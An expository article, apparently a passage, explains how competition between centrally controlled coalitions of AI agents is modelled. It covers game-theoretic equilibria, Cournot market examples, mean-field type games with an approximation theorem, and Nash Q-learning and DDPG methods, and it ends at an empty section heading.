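# Coalitions of AI agents run by central controllers

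## What are coalitions, central controllers and group policies?

A coalition of AI agents is a set of agents that act on one joint plan. A central controller chooses the plan, and can be a scheduling program, one of the agents, a company or a person. Where several coalitions share an environment, the agents within each coalition cooperate while the coalitions compete. For example, two competing retailers might each control their pricing agents from a single server, or two fleets of delivery robots, each with its own dispatcher, might work the same streets.

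Two fields study such systems. Research on multi-agent learning, which trains programs by trial and error alongside other programs, usually takes the groups as given and looks for the plan that each controller should adopt. Cooperative game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, studies which groups would form and how their members would split what they earn. Both fields use the terms "player", "cooperation" and "equilibrium", though not always in the same sense.

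### Agents, rewards and equilibrium

An agent is an AI system that can act and receives its own reward, a number measuring how well things turned out for it. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each situation the agent might meet. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard problem for a single learner. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, acts and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. When there are several agents in the environment, each agent's reward and the next state depend on what all of them do, and the setting is called a Markov game.

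A strategic game leaves out the passage of time. It consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff it can get, given the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Let p_i(s) be player i's payoff from the combination s, and let (s; r_i) be the same combination except that player i switches to r_i. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if p_i(s) ≥ p_i(s; r_i) for every player i and every alternative r_i. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided that players may randomise.

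An equilibrium can be bad for every agent in it. One of Nash's examples has the form now called the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| Agent 1 defects | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 10 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −1 by defecting and −10 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 9 either way. The same holds for agent 2, so in the only equilibrium both defect and get −1 each, although they would get 1 each if both cooperated.

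If one controller instead chooses both agents' actions to maximize their combined reward, it has both cooperate, because the combined rewards in the four cells are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The agents and their rewards are the same as before, but no one can now change one agent's action for that agent's benefit alone.

A group policy is the rule a central controller uses to tell every member of the coalition how to act in each situation. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on large populations of cooperating agents, calls the controller a "central unit" that finds the best combination of strategies and sends each agent its part. Shao, Shen and Laurière (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games*, call it a "central player" and use a narrower kind of group policy, in which all agents in a coalition follow one common rule and each makes its own random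 draw from it. This restriction matters in a small group. Suppose two identical agents in identical situations must cover two doors. A controller that can address them separately sends one to each door. Under a common rule, the best option is for each agent to toss a coin, which covers both doors half the time. The restriction matters less in a coalition of thousands, because the share of agents at each door will be close to the probability in the rule.

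### Agreements that bind and agreements that must enforce themselves

Whether the two agents could just agree to cooperate, without a controller, depends on what happens to an agent that breaks the agreement. Game theory has two traditions on this question.

In non-cooperative theory, no outside power enforces agreements between players. Nash also assumed that players neither collaborate nor communicate. Later work often lets them communicate, but an agreement must still be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does best by keeping it. A promise to cooperate in the game above is not self-enforcing, since an agent that expects its partner to keep the promise gains 9 by breaking its own. But if the two agents meet repeatedly, the threat of future defection may be enough to sustain cooperation. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) pointed out in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* that a self-enforcing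 agreement must be a Nash equilibrium, but that this is not sufficient, because several players may profit by departing from it together. For example, two agents might be at an equilibrium that gives each a payoff of 1 when another equilibrium would give each 5, so both would gain by switching together even though neither would gain by switching alone.

Cooperative game theory assumes that agreements are binding. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, attributes the difference between cooperative and non-cooperative theory to the source of enforcement: the state can enforce a contract, whereas players without contracts have only their own credible threats. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, defines a coalition as a set of "willing signatories to a binding agreement" and assumes that agreements can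 be made binding at no cost. Ray says he does not believe this assumption himself ("I certainly do not"), but he defends it because in many situations it does little harm to suppose that people will honour what they sign.

A central controller can satisfy this assumption fairly literally. Nash, describing cooperative games in passing, wrote of coalitions "enforced by an umpire". A controller that executes its members' actions goes further than an umpire, because the members have no chance to break their word. But if the controller only sends recommendations and each agent can still act for itself, the agents are back in the dilemma, with the same 9 to gain by ignoring the advice. A model in which agents are simply taken to follow a central unit's strategies still assumes that agreements are binding.

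A controller need not reproduce every feature of a binding agreement. Signatories consent to an agreement, but an owner can install a controller over agents that were never given a choice. *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (Nash, 2008) does give players a choice, because they accept another player as the agent that acts for them. Signatories also bargain over the terms, whereas a controller pursues the objective it was given, which may not be the members' combined reward.

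Systems with several controllers draw on both cooperative and non-cooperative game theory, because actions within a group are as good as fixed by contract while no agreement binds the groups to each other. Serrano (2020) observes that work on coalition formation has blurred the line between these two branches in this way, and considers that healthy. The model divides all the agents into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one. This division is called the coalition structure. Each coalition is then treated as a single player. In Chan's version, the new player can use any combination of its members' strategies, and its payoff is the sum of theirs. An equilibrium between coalitions is a set of group policies such that no controller can raise its own coalition's reward by changing its policy while the other controllers keep theirs. If every agent forms a coalition of one, this is the ordinary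 Nash equilibrium. If a single coalition contains every agent, there are no rivals and the problem becomes joint optimisation.

Ray's definition is slightly more general, since he does not always add the members' payoffs together. A coalition in his equilibrium has no alternative joint action that would make its members better off. Adding the payoffs is natural when members can pay one another, because they can then divide any gain in the total so that everyone benefits.

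### What a second group changes

With one pair of agents, the controller's effect was entirely beneficial. Suppose there are two such pairs, A and B, each facing the dilemma above, and each agent that cooperates also lowers the reward of each agent in the other pair by 2. Cooperating might mean jamming a rival's signals or buying up a part that both pairs need. The table shows the reward per agent, with pair A's first.

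| | Pair B has no controller | Pair B has a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A has no controller | −1, −1 | −5, 1 |
| Pair A has a controller | 1, −5 | −3, −3 |

A controller still has its own two agents cooperate whatever the other pair does, since each act of cooperation adds 2 to its pair's total. When only pair A has a controller, its agents rise from −1 to 1 and the outsiders fall from −1 to −5. When both pairs have one, every agent ends at −3, which is worse than the −1 they get with no controllers. The two pairs are now in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. A single controller over all four agents would have them all defect, because each act of cooperation takes 4 from the other pair and adds only 2 to its own.

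Ray's model of conflict is similar. Each coalition spends resources to win a prize, and its chance of winning is its share of all the resources spent. Two coalitions that spend equally have equal chances. If the members of one agree to double their spending, its chance rises to two thirds and the other's falls to one third, so better cooperation within one coalition lowers the other's chance of winning.

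A coalition can also benefit outsiders. If the example is changed so that a cooperating agent gives 2 to each member of the other pair, and only pair A has a controller, A's agents get 1 each, while the uncontrolled outsiders keep defecting and get 3. Ray gives the example of pollution control, where a group of countries that cuts its emissions also cleans the air for countries that didn't sign the agreement. Du and colleagues class a contest between two teams as a "mixed" setting, one that combines cooperative and competitive motives. The label is apt because calling a group "cooperative" describes how it treats its members and doesn't settle how it affects anyone else.

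### The market example

A small market will serve to put numbers on these ideas. Several AI selling agents offer the same good. Each chooses a quantity, zero or more, without first seeing what the others have chosen, and the market then sets a single price for all of them. The price net of the cost of producing a unit is 12 minus the total quantity. If agent i sells q_i and all the agents together sell Q, agent i's reward is

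q_i × (12 − Q).

Once the total quantity passes 12, every unit sells at a loss. All agents have the same unit cost, and a coalition's reward is the sum of its members' rewards. This is Cournot competition, in which sellers choose quantities and the market sets the price. Ray and Chan both use versions of it for cartels of firms. In Ray's notation, the price is A − bx and the unit cost is c, so the market here has A − c = 12 and b = 1.

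An example shows why the grouping matters, without solving for the equilibrium. Suppose three agents sell 2 units each, for a total of 6. The net price is 6, and each agent earns 12. If one agent sells 3 instead, the net price falls to 5, so that agent earns 15 and the other two earn 10 each. An agent acting for itself would make this change because it gains 3. A controller running all three would not, because their combined reward would fall from 36 to 35. A controller running only the agent that expands and one other would make the change, because the pair's reward would rise from 24 to 25 and the controller doesn't count the third agent's loss of 2.

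### Three choices behind every such system

A description of any system of this kind must specify who belongs to each group, who sets the group's policy, and how the group's reward is shared among its members, because the rules of the market alone don't determine what will happen in it.

Who sets the policy matters because that party also chooses the controller's objective. Shao and colleagues simply assume that each central player maximises its coalition's average reward, which is enough for a mathematical model. In a market, the controller has an owner with its own interests. A firm that owns two selling agents would presumably want to maximise their combined profit. A sales platform that runs the same two agents for a percentage of revenue bears none of the production costs, so it might prefer them to sell more than would maximise their profit.

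How a coalition shares its reward is a separate question from what policy it follows. In Chan's cartels, firms have different costs, so a cartel does best when the lowest-cost firm supplies everything and the others shut down. The idle firms would have little reason to take part unless the cartel gave them some of the profit. In the example market, costs are equal, and a controller with two agents is indifferent between having each sell 2 and having one of them sell 4, although the agents' own rewards are very different in the two cases. In some models, the question of sharing doesn't arise. In the fully cooperative setting that Du and colleagues describe, all agents receive one common reward, and a learning method can treat them as a single decision-maker. However, the common reward doesn't show whose action earned it.

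The two literatures differ most clearly in how they treat membership. Shao and colleagues fix the coalitions in advance, whereas Ray seeks to explain which coalitions form, and Chan works out a separate game for every possible division of the players. The number of divisions grows quickly: three agents can group themselves in 5 ways, four in 15, and ten in 115,975. When membership can change, it also matters whether a controller maximises its coalition's total or its average per member. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* notes that the same policy maximises both while the group's size is fixed. But suppose a coalition of two earns 24 and would earn 30 with a third member. Admitting the newcomer would raise the total by 6 and lower the average from 12 to 10, so a controller that maximises the total would admit it and one that maximises the average would not.

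## How is competition between centrally controlled groups modelled?

The simplest model of competition between groups treats each coalition as a single player with its members' joint strategies and summed payoffs. Chan calls the result a composite game. It has fewer players than the original game, but each has more strategies. For example, two agents with three strategies each become one player with nine.

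Chan traces this approach, which was named later, to work by Ichiishi in 1981, Hart and Kurz in 1983 and Zhao in 1992. That work treated play as cooperative within coalitions and non-cooperative between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had earlier valued a coalition at the most it could guarantee itself against hostile outsiders. That is reasonable when one side's gain is the other's loss, but Chan considers it too pessimistic for a market, where outsiders could always flood the market until nobody made a profit. Every coalition that left anyone out would be valued at nothing because of this threat, even though it is hardly credible.

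### The market example solved

In the example market, suppose k controllers run all the agents between them. If one group sells q and the others together sell Y, the group's reward is q × (12 − Y − q). The controller's best reply is the quantity that maximises this reward, q = (12 − Y)/2. Rearranging gives q = 12 − Y − q, so each group's quantity equals the net price. All groups face the same net price, so they sell the same quantity, and the condition becomes q = 12 − kq. Each group therefore sells 12/(k + 1) at a net price of 12/(k + 1) and earns 144/(k + 1)². Chan derives a more general formula for cartels with different costs, which reduces to this one when all costs are equal.

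With three agents, the results are as follows.

| Coalition structure | Controllers | Quantity per group | Net price | Reward per group | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate agents | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| A pair and an outsider | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| All three together | 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

A group's reward depends on how many controllers there are, not on how many agents each one runs. The pair and the outsider each earn 16, so each member of the pair gets 8 if they share equally. Without a controller, each member would have earned 9. The controller cuts the pair's combined sales from 6 to 4 because it counts the harm that each member's sales do to the other, and the outsider responds by raising its own sales from 3 to 4.

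The pair would still earn 18 if its controller could promise to keep selling 6, because the outsider's best reply to 6 is 3. But the promise isn't self-enforcing, because if the outsider sold 3, the controller would do better to sell 4.5 and earn 20.25. An outsider that foresees this will sell more than 3. The only outcome that neither side wants to change is the one where each side sells 4 units.

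### Deviations by one agent and by a whole group

Giving a group a controller changes which deviations an equilibrium has to withstand. *Mean-field games among teams* (Subramanian, Kumar and Mahajan, 2023) illustrates this with a game between a pair of agents and an outsider. One member of the pair chooses Top or Bottom, the other chooses Left or Right, and the outsider chooses I or II. Each cell lists the two members' rewards, then the outsider's.

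| Pair's joint action | Outsider plays I | Outsider plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 3, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Top, Right | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 5 |
| Bottom, Left | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Bottom, Right | 1, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |

If all three agents act for themselves, each of the four cells with positive rewards is a Nash equilibrium, because any agent that deviates alone brings everyone's reward to zero. A controller running the pair can switch both members' actions at once. This raises their rewards from 1 to 3 when the outsider plays I and the pair plays Bottom and Right, and from 1 to 2 when the outsider plays II and the pair plays Top and Right. The only remaining equilibria in which nobody randomises are (Top, Left, I) and (Bottom, Left, II). Subramanian and colleagues call a combination a "Team-Nash equilibrium" if no team can gain by changing its members' actions together.

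The outsider loses its two best outcomes, which gave it 5 and 3. The pair gains, but its controller doesn't guarantee it the better of the two remaining equilibria. The pair's total is 6 in one and 4 in the other. This would be a problem for Chan, who wants to assign a single number to each coalition and so requires every solution of a composite game to give the same payoffs.

In this game, both equilibria between the controllers are also equilibria between individuals, because the two members always receive the same reward and so never disagree about a change. In other games, an equilibrium between controllers may not be one between individuals. In the market, for example, selling 2 units each is an equilibrium when one controller runs all three sellers, but not when the sellers act for themselves.

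### Groups whose situation changes over time

A composite game does not model time, and it treats every joint action as a separate strategy, so it does not suit a fleet of a thousand robots that must keep moving. Subramanian and colleagues have such cases in mind, including ride-sharing companies in one city, firms that pool electricity customers and bid in the same market, and a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which teams of radios competed for the airwaves.

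Shao and colleagues' m-coalition game adds time and gives each agent its own state. The table lists the game's parts and illustrates them with the smallest game on which the researchers test their methods. In that game, two coalitions occupy three positions arranged in a ring. Coalition 1 is penalised for moving and for being where coalition 2 is, and coalition 2 tries to match coalition 1's positions.

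| Symbol | Meaning | In the three-position game |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of coalitions, each with one controller | 2 |
| N_i | Number of agents in coalition i | Any number, say 100 |
| Sⁱ, Aⁱ | Finite sets of states and actions for an agent in coalition i | Three positions; move left, stay or move right |
| x_t^{ij} | State of agent j in coalition i at time t | That agent's position |
| μ_tⁱ | Share of coalition i's agents in each state at time t | For example, 50%, 30% and 20% |
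| μ_t | The distributions of all m coalitions together | Where both coalitions are |
| pⁱ(x′ ∣ x, a, μ) | Probability that an agent in state x that takes action a moves to state x′ | The intended move, disturbed by chance |
| rⁱ(x, a, μ) | The agent's reward for that step | Penalties for moving, overlap or mismatch |
| πⁱ(a ∣ x, μ) | The group policy: the probability of action a for an agent in state x | How likely an agent at each position is to move |

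At each step, every agent in coalition i draws an action from πⁱ, independently of the others. It then collects its reward and moves to a new state. The controller wants to maximise the average discounted reward of its agents,

Jⁱ(π¹, …, πᵐ) = (1/N_i) × Σ_j E[Σ_t γᵗ r_t^{ij}],

where γ is the discount factor, r_t^{ij} is the reward of agent j at time t, and E denotes the expected value. Write π⁻ⁱ for the policies of all controllers except i. A set of policies π* is an equilibrium between the controllers if

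Jⁱ(πⁱ; π*⁻ⁱ) ≤ Jⁱ(π*ⁱ; π*⁻ⁱ)

for every coalition i and every alternative policy πⁱ.

Exploitability measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. Each controller's possible gain is the highest reward it could get against the others' current policies minus the reward it gets now. Exploitability is the sum of these gains over all controllers, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium.

In the market, exploitability depends heavily on how the agents are grouped. Suppose three agents sell 2 units each. With a separate controller for each agent, each controller could raise its reward from 12 to 16 by selling 4 units, so exploitability is 12. With one controller for a pair and another for the third agent, the pair's controller could gain 1 and the other could gain 4, so exploitability is 5. With one controller for all three, exploitability is 0. These figures use total rewards. Shao and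 colleagues use averages, which would halve the pair's gain and reduce the exploitability of that grouping from 5 to 4.5.

A controller in this model looks at the distributions and announces a rule for each state, such as "at position 2, move left with probability 0.3", and each agent applies the rule for the state it is in. Agents know their own states but not their teammates', so a controller that chose each agent's action directly would need information it might not have. Subramanian and colleagues call such a rule a prescription. They prove that the equilibria of a game in which one "virtual player" per team chooses prescriptions correspond exactly to the Team-Nash equilibria of the original game.

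Both models assume that everyone can see the distributions of all the groups, including their rivals'. A dispatcher, for example, would have to know what share of the competing fleet is in each district. *Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams* (2023), which studies contests where one team's gain is the other's loss, explains why policies need this information by comparing opposing teams with crowds of selfish agents. An agent's policy needn't react to such a crowd, because the crowd's path in equilibrium is predictable, but an opposing team can send its population along different paths, and a good policy has to respond to the one it takes.

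### The limit of large groups

Using distributions, which record only the number of agents at each position, greatly simplifies the problem. A hundred agents with three possible positions each have 3¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, if it matters which agent is where, but only 5,151 distributions. Even so, two such coalitions have about 26.5 million combinations of distributions, and a single coalition of 10,000 agents has about 50 million distributions.

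The model becomes simpler still if each N_i goes to infinity while m stays the same, because chance then averages out within each coalition. If the policy sends each agent at some position left with probability 0.3, then 30% of the agents there go left, and the next distribution can be calculated directly from the current one. One representative agent per coalition is enough to calculate the average reward. This model is called a mean-field type game, after the statistical physics term for replacing many separate interactions with their overall effect.

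An individual agent has no influence in this limit, but a controller still has a lot, because changing its policy changes the distribution of its whole coalition. Subramanian and colleagues point out that when the number of teams stays fixed, we therefore can't use the usual argument for large populations, in which every decision-maker becomes negligible.

Random events that affect many agents at once do not average out across a team. A storm delays every robot in the city, and a software fault may stop one entire fleet. *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2025) includes both shocks that hit everyone and shocks that hit one team. It also lets a controller randomise for its whole team before the individual agents make their own draws, which can make the team as a whole harder to predict. If each of 10,000 robots tosses its own coin to go north or south, about half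 will go each way, and a rival can count on that. If the controller tosses one coin for the entire fleet, the rival can't tell where the fleet will be.

### How well the limit describes finite groups

Real groups are finite, so the limit is useful only if its equilibria are nearly equilibria for them. Shao and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. It assumes that rewards always lie between −R and R, for some number R, and that small changes in the distributions have small effects. More precisely, if the distributions change by a distance d, the reward changes by at most L_r × d, the transition probabilities by at most L_p × d, and the action probabilities in the group policies by at most L_π × d. Here the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in their shares, and with several coalitions it is the largest of these sums. Mathematicians call such bounds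 Lipschitz conditions. The theorem also requires that

γ(1 + L_π + L_p) < 1.

Suppose that the controllers of finite groups all adopt equilibrium policies from the limiting game. Then no controller can gain more than

ε = C × max_i (|Sⁱ|√|Aⁱ| / √N_i)

by switching to another policy. |Sⁱ| and |Aⁱ| are the numbers of states and actions, and C is a constant that depends on R, the discount factor and the three L's but not on the size of the groups.

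The proof first compares the path of the actual distributions with the path in the limit. They differ slightly at the start because a finite group is a random sample. At each later step, the existing gap can grow by a factor of at most 1 + L_π + L_p, since agents that see slightly different distributions act and move slightly differently. The agents' random choices of action also add a new error of at most |S|√|A|/√N. (The square root is the usual one for averages: the typical error in the average of N independent draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.)

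The next step uses the gap between distributions to bound the gap between rewards. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, while the gap between distributions may grow like (1 + L_π + L_p)ᵗ. The condition on γ ensures that the weight shrinks faster than the gap grows, so the sum of the weighted gaps over all future steps is finite. For any set of policies that the theorem covers, a controller's reward in the finite game therefore differs from its reward in the limit by at most M|S|√|A|/√N, where M is a constant.

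Suppose a controller in the finite game deviates. Moving from the finite game to the limit changes its reward by at most M|S|√|A|/√N. In the limit, the controller gains nothing by deviating, because the original policies are an equilibrium there. Moving back to the finite game changes the reward by at most the same amount. The total gain is therefore at most 2M|S|√|A|/√N, so C = 2M.

The printed proof has a small gap. It sets each group's next distribution equal to its expected value given the current states and actions, which ignores the randomness in where agents end up. Including that randomness would add an error of at most √(|S|/N) per step, which is no larger than the existing term, so the theorem's rate still holds with a larger constant.

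In the three-position game, |S| = |A| = 3, so |S|√|A| is about 5.2. The bound is 0.52C with 100 agents in each coalition and 0.052C with 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in agents reduces it tenfold. If coalitions of different sizes have the same numbers of states and actions, the smallest one determines the bound, so the bound is still 0.52C when a coalition of 10,000 faces one of 100.

How informative these numbers are depends on C, which is large in the proof. The reward at each step is between −R and R, so no change of policy can gain more than 2R/(1 − γ). The proof's formula for M makes C at least twice this maximum. With 100 agents, the bound is therefore larger than any possible gain and gives no information. With 10,000, it is still at least a tenth of the maximum. The actual error is probably much smaller, since the proof adds up worst cases. If each of 100 agents independently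 picks a given position with probability 1/3, the share that does so typically differs from 1/3 by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, the difference is about half a point. The theorem is more useful for showing how fast the error shrinks as the number of agents grows than as a guarantee for a group of a particular size.

The conditions are also fairly demanding. If L_π + L_p is 0.25, the discount factor must be below 0.8, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than 11% of an immediate one. With a discount factor of 0.99, L_π + L_p must be about 0.01 or less, so agents can hardly respond to the distributions. The limit may still be a good approximation when the condition fails, but this proof doesn't establish that. The restriction on L_π also applies to the deviating controller. A policy such as "go south as soon as more than half of the rival fleet is in the north" changes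 abruptly at one half, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large gain from adopting it.

Subramanian and colleagues avoid the condition on discounting by considering a game with a fixed number of steps. They also get an error proportional to 1/√N for the smallest team, if each team's total future cost changes gradually with the distributions. But their bound adds up errors over all the steps, so it tends to grow with the length of the game.

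Both theorems assume that the limiting game has an equilibrium. *Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control Problems* (2019) gave several sets of sufficient conditions for an equilibrium to exist between two competing populations, each under a central planner. Lambrecht and Laurière prove existence in a more general setting, with any finite number of teams and compact state and action spaces, which include all finite ones. They illustrate their conditions with a game in which the teams' contributions to rewards and transitions add up. They do not prove that their equilibria carry over to finite teams. One can't just combine their theorem with that of Shao and colleagues, because the equilibrium's policies may not change gradually. The equilibrium may also require a controller to randomise for its whole team, which the policies in the m-coalition game don't allow.

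### Mean-field games, mean-field control and mean-field type games

Three models with similar names all let the number of agents go to infinity but differ in who makes decisions. In a mean-field game, each agent acts for itself and chooses its best policy, taking the distribution of the population as given. In equilibrium, these choices reproduce that distribution. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) includes a proof that such an equilibrium is approximately a Nash equilibrium in a large finite population. The proof considers only deviations by single agents.

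In mean-field control, one planner chooses a policy for the entire population. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025) explains that the population's distribution then changes with the policy, because everyone uses it, whereas a mean-field game holds the distribution fixed while the policy varies. The planner therefore accounts for the crowding its instructions cause, while a selfish agent ignores its own effect on crowding. The overview also describes the price of anarchy, which measures the inefficiency of selfish behaviour as an average agent's cost in the mean-field game divided by its cost under the planner.

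A mean-field type game has several planners, each controlling one group. Each planner accounts for how its policy changes its own group's distribution, as in mean-field control, but treats the other planners' policies as given, as in a game. With only one group, the game reduces to mean-field control.

The example market has no changing states, but it shows roughly how far apart the three can be. Suppose it has 100 sellers.

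| Who controls the 100 sellers | Total quantity | Total reward | Corresponding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller controls itself | 11.9 | 1.4 | Mean-field game |
| Two controllers with 50 sellers each | 8 | 32 | Mean-field type game |
| One controller | 6 | 36 | Mean-field control |

As the number of independent sellers grows, their total reward falls towards zero. If two controllers run the sellers, the total stays at 32 regardless of their number. Modelling two large coalitions as many selfish agents would therefore greatly underestimate their total reward, and modelling them as one cooperative group would leave out the competition between them.

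*How can the tragedy of the commons be prevented?* (2024) distinguishes mean-field type games from multi-population mean-field games, in which the populations differ from one another but every agent is selfish. It also studies a mixed case, with one cooperative subgroup and one selfish subgroup in the same population. *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025) considers "mean field control games", in which the number of groups goes to infinity along with the number of agents in each. Agents cooperate within their group, but each group is too small to affect the others. In the market, 99 controllers would each sell 0.12 units at a net price of 0.12, much as 99 separate sellers would, no matter how many agents each controller had.

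### What the model leaves out

Subramanian and colleagues specify the teams in advance and don't investigate how teams form or how members divide their rewards. The m-coalition game has the same limits. It also assumes that all agents in a coalition have the same possible states and actions, the same reward function and the same distribution of starting states, and that they follow the same policy. Every member therefore expects the same reward before the game begins, so maximising the average also maximises what each member expects, and members have no reason to disagree. Their actual rewards will differ, since some robots will end up in crowded districts.

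The assumption that members are alike is easy to relax mathematically. Subramanian and colleagues suggest making an agent's type part of its state, so that a robot's state might be "fast, in district 2", with a speed that never changes. But having two types doubles the number of states, which doubles the bound in the approximation theorem, and it takes four times as many agents to bring the bound back down. Different types also raise the question of shares again, because a controller that maximises the average reward may give all the profitable work to the fast robots, as Chan's cartels give all production to the firm with the lowest costs. The slow robots then no longer expect the same reward as the rest.

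The m-coalition game builds fixed membership into its reward functions. Rewards depend on the share of each coalition's agents in each state, not on the number of agents. If a thousand robots moved from one fleet to the other and these shares stayed the same, every reward would stay the same too, even though the fleets' sizes had changed. The reward functions therefore have to account for the fleets' relative sizes from the start. To find out whether two coalitions would gain by merging, one has to define a second game with its own reward functions and compare the equilibria of the two games.

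## Can the groups' equilibrium policies be computed and carried out?

If all the other controllers keep their policies fixed, the remaining one faces an ordinary decision process, like a single learner. Shao and colleagues write out this process for their m-coalition game in the limit of large groups. The state is the list of every coalition's distribution, and an action is a complete rule for the controller's own agents. The rivals' policies become part of the environment because they help determine the next distributions and the controller can't change them. Any standard learning method then applies. In the example market, a controller facing an outsider that always sells 3 could find its best reply of 4.5 by trial and error.

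### Why learning is harder when every controller adapts

When all the controllers learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing. Suppose three sellers in the market each sell 2, and each round they all switch to their best reply to what the others sold in the previous round. The others' sales total 4, so each seller switches to 4. The net price falls to zero, and since the others' sales now total 8, each seller switches back to 2. The sellers keep alternating between 2 and 4 and never settle at the equilibrium quantity of 3. With two sellers the same procedure works, because the distance from equilibrium halves every round. With four, the swings grow until every seller alternates between selling nothing and selling 6.

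Taking turns solves the problem in this market. If the three sellers revise one at a time, their successive choices are 4, 3, 2.5, 3.25 and so on, approaching 3. But it doesn't always work. If one fleet's goal is to be where the other is, and the other's goal is to be somewhere else, they will keep moving forever.

Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, prove that taking turns does work when both sides receive the same reward. They study a central agent that can observe only k of its many local agents at a time. The central agent learns a near-best reply to the local agents' policy, then the local agents learn one to the central agent's policy, and so on. Apart from small learning errors, each change raises the common reward, so the process can't cycle. It ends near an equilibrium, though not necessarily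 the best one, with an error roughly proportional to 1/√k. Competing controllers generally have no common reward that every change would raise.

### Nash Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard method for a single learner, keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each estimating the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the learner moves the entry for that state and action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With several controllers, each controller's best action depends on what the others do. Hu and Wellman's Nash Q-learning (2003) therefore keeps a value for every combination of actions and uses an equilibrium value instead of the best action's value.

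Their method needs finitely many states and actions, whereas distributions and rules vary continuously. Shao and colleagues replace both with finite grids and round each new distribution to the nearest grid point. Each controller then repeats four steps:

1. Observe the current distributions s. With a probability that falls during training, pick a rule at random in order to explore. Otherwise, pick a rule according to the equilibrium of the current tables.
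2. Observe every controller's rule and reward, and the next distributions s′.
3. Treat the table entries for s′ as the payoffs of a one-off game between the controllers, known as the stage game, and find a Nash equilibrium of it. Let Nashⁱ(s′) be controller i's expected payoff in that equilibrium.
4. Update the entry for the rules just used:

Qⁱ(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) ← (1 − α) × Qⁱ(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) + α × [rⁱ + γ × Nashⁱ(s′)],

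where α is the learning rate. For example, if the old entry is 10, the reward is 4, the equilibrium value of the next state is 20, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new entry is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (4 + 18) = 11.2.

The method relies on a proof by Shao and colleagues that a set of policies is an equilibrium of the whole game exactly when, in every state, the rules it prescribes are an equilibrium of the single-step stage game built from the true values.

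By the convergence theorem, the tables approach the equilibrium values of the discretised game under three conditions. The controllers must try every combination of state and actions infinitely often. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The third condition is very strong. Either every stage game that comes up during learning must have an outcome that gives every controller its highest possible payoff, or every one must have a saddle point, an equilibrium at which each controller would gain if another departed from it. The updates must also use the payoffs from these outcomes.

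Controllers that can all get their highest payoff at once have no real conflict, and saddle points are typical of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The example market has neither a shared best outcome nor a saddle point. With two controllers, each sells 4 and earns 16 in equilibrium, but either would earn 36 if it sold 6 and its rival sold nothing. The equilibrium isn't a saddle point because a rival that raised its sales to 5 would cut the other controller's reward to 12. Shao and colleagues report that the algorithm seems to work well in practice even when the condition fails, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

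A further theorem bounds the error from using grids, and this bound shrinks in proportion to their spacing. But the theorem assumes that each stage game has a unique outcome that is best for every controller, so it doesn't cover real competition.

The tables also grow very quickly. With three positions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, each coalition has 66 possible distributions. A rule assigns each position one of 66 probability distributions over the three moves, so a controller has 66³, or 287,496, possible rules. With two controllers, each table would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ entries, so in practice the grid of rules has to be much coarser. With 25 positions and probabilities still in steps of 0.1, a single coalition has about 131 million possible distributions.

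### The deep learning version

For larger games, Shao and colleagues replace the tables with an adaptation of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for single learners. Each controller has two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes all the coalitions' distributions as input and outputs a rule for the agents. The critic estimates the coalition's future reward from the distributions and the rule. During training, the controllers add noise to their rules to explore, and they store what happened. They repeatedly sample at random from this store and adjust each critic to predict the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They then adjust each actor in the direction that its critic predicts would raise the reward.

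This version needs no grid and solves no stage games. However, each critic takes only its own controller's rule as input and treats the rivals as part of the environment, so the stored experience becomes outdated as the rivals change their policies. Shao and colleagues have no proof that the method converges, let alone to an equilibrium. The actor always gives the same rule for the same distributions, so the method can't represent an equilibrium in which a controller must randomise for its whole coalition.

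### What the experiments found

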